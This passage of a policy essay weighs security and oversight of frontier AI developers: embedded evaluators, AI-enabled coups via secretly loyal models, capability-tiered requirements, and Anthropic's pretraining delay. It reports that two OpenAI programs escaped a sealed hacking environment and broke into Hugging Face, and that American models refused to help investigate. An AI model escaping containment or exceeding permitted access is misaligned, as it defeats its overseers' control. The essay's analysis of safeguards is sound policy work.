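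Security has benefits that do not depend on the lead over China. It keeps North Korea and other governments from obtaining models they could not soon build themselves, and isolated networks can help contain the models. Cain reports that in July 2026, two OpenAI programs practicing hacking on a supposedly sealed computer got out and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

### Who would check work done in secret?

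If developers stop publishing their methods, outside researchers will find fewer of their mistakes. Bothe's error is an argument for secrecy, but it is also a warning, because a developer that works in isolation could make a similar error about the safety of its own model.

The best reply is to let outsiders check the models from inside the companies. Amodei wants a law requiring developers to accept "embedded evaluators," independent experts with roughly the same access as employees, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. They could examine unpublished models without making them public. But a few evaluators cannot replace a research community, and they would need the right to report problems publicly or at least to Congress. Developers could also publish safety findings while keeping training methods secret, although some research contributes to both safety and training.

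Secrecy could also help someone seize power. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, describes three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials, who may refuse illegal orders, with AI that obeys. Someone could secretly train a model to be loyal to them. A small group could keep the most capable models for itself. Strict need-to-know rules make a hidden loyalty harder to notice, and a single state project could give a president exclusive access to the best models.

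Aschenbrenner answers that private control is worse. He would rather trust courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders than unelected company executives. His argument is persuasive as long as a government needs people to carry out its orders, but obedient AI would weaken that safeguard. The Pentagon's use of a supply-chain law against Anthropic after a contract dispute also gives developers reason to fear that officials would misuse security powers.

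Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* includes information security among its remedies, since an intruder could plant a secret loyalty in a model. Forethought also recommends giving several independent groups access to the best models, telling overseers how developers use their computing power, and buying military AI from more than one company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven safeguards for a government-controlled project, including plans in case weights are stolen or insiders try to seize power.

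These safeguards add some risk of theft. If 30 outside overseers joined a core team of 300, spies would have 10 percent more people to try to recruit. The added risk seems acceptable because the safeguards would make it harder for insiders to misuse a model in secret.

### Protection without duties?

Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of large technology companies, told Marketplace that AI companies handle technology important to defense without the security and oversight expected of defense contractors. Ibrahim, a senior fellow there, said some companies may not want that oversight (*AI labs are becoming espionage targets*, 2026). Ringer (2026) makes a related objection in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, arguing that executives use public fear to get rules that suit them and warning against letting companies "launder responsibility"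 for what they built.

Defense contractors accept obligations to the government as well as help from it. Government inspectors work inside some of their factories, auditors examine costs on many contracts, and companies that lie about their compliance can face large penalties. An AI company that received intelligence briefings and help with vetting but refused inspections would be getting government help on better terms than defense contractors do.

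Expensive rules can also protect large companies from competition. Security costs of $500 million a year would take about 4 percent of a company's revenue if it earned $14 billion, but all of it if it earned $500 million. A large developer might therefore welcome a strict rule that a smaller competitor could not afford to follow.

Amodei's proposals are some evidence against the simplest version of this objection. He wants mandatory testing and audits, and he wants the government to be able to block dangerous training runs, all of which would burden Anthropic. A company can still benefit from a rule that burdens it, so lawmakers should judge each rule by its effects, not by who supports it. They could make government help conditional on inspections and prompt reporting of break-ins, and exempt companies whose models are well behind the frontier.

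### Middle positions

Four proposals would do more than the current voluntary offers without putting the state in charge of research.

| Proposal | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements that rise with capability | Spares weaker models | Testing may come after the weights already exist |
| Protection for a small core | Slows fewer people | Does not cover a model that the public uses |
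| Critical infrastructure status | Quick, with an agency in charge | Mostly voluntary |
| Delay until security catches up | Keeps the riskiest weights from existing too early | Gives time to rivals that do not wait |

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes hazard levels for AI, with requirements that rise with capability. The levels are modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories, and would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. NIST, the national laboratories and other agencies would have six months to publish them. Independent examiners would work inside companies to verify the safeguards for each level. Officials should probably add the ability to do AI research to the levels, because a model could score low on weapons and still be extremely valuable to a foreign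 state.

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised defenses against theft by states once a model could dramatically speed up AI progress, but left the details for later. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure* objected that the promise was not credible without a plan.

Timing is the hardest part. If a developer tests a finished model in June 2027 and finds that it needs defenses that take 18 months to build, the weights would lack adequate protection until December 2028 unless the developer took them offline or deleted them. Examiners would therefore have to set the security level before training starts, based on the planned computing power and the previous model's abilities.

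Aschenbrenner estimates that only dozens of people at a developer need the full details of any one breakthrough. The developer could vet and monitor those people closely and let everyone else work normally. If this slowed research by only 2 percent and lowered the yearly risk of theft to 8 percent, it would be worth the delay with an 8-month lead whenever the original risk was above about 11 percent, instead of 21 percent.

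Keeping the core of machines small is harder. Aschenbrenner warns that the computers serving customers will probably outnumber those used for training and will need the same protection, because they also hold the weights. A developer could sell only weaker models and keep the strongest inside the core, but it would lose revenue, and some customers would turn to downloadable Chinese models. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in after American models refused to help.

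The government could designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with a lead agency and a formal channel to companies. It gave election systems a similar status in January 2017, after Russian hacking. States got priority for voluntary federal help, without the federal takeover of elections that state officials had feared. An information-sharing center for election offices opened in 2018, but the federal government stopped funding it in 2025.

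The election example suggests that the government can grant this status quickly and that the help that comes with it can end just as quickly. The status could also bring AI developers more clearly under the incident-reporting rules that Congress told CISA to write in 2022. It would not by itself require developers to encrypt weights or allow inspections.

### Delaying development until security catches up

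Harjas argues that developers should not advance AI further until they can prevent theft by states, because theft would erase the lead that was supposed to leave time for safety work. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI progress. They wanted the option to gain time for several purposes, including better security.

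Anthropic has since delayed a model partly for this reason. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main aims were to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

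The announcement followed Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress so that work on risks could keep up (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In the new essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei still says a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

Forecasters expect the delay to have little effect on the pace of AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

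Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this up would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they are not independent.

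These figures measure how much later dangerous AI arrives, not how much harder it becomes to steal. The effect on theft depends on what security work Anthropic finishes before the new weights exist. In six weeks, Anthropic could remove unnecessary accounts or move weights to fewer machines, but it could not build a shielded data center. The delay also postpones the early weeks of training, when the unfinished weights would be worth least to a thief. Outsiders cannot tell what Anthropic has improved, and one reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company was between training runs anyway. Embedded evaluators could check both.

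Securing one developer also achieves little if spies can steal a similar model from another. Suppose three developers have similar models and each faces an independent 10 percent yearly risk of theft. The chance that at least one loses its model is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. If one developer cuts its risk to 2 percent, that chance falls only to 21 percent. If all three do, it falls to 6 percent. This is a strong argument for a legal requirement that covers every frontier developer. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation could come before an international agreement.

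A law could forbid training above a certain level until inspectors had confirmed specific defenses. The wait would depend on which defenses the law required. Limits on access and copying might take weeks or months. SL5 protection may not be available until 2028 or 2029, so waiting for it could take longer than the US lead over China. If it did, the United States would fall behind unless China slowed down too.
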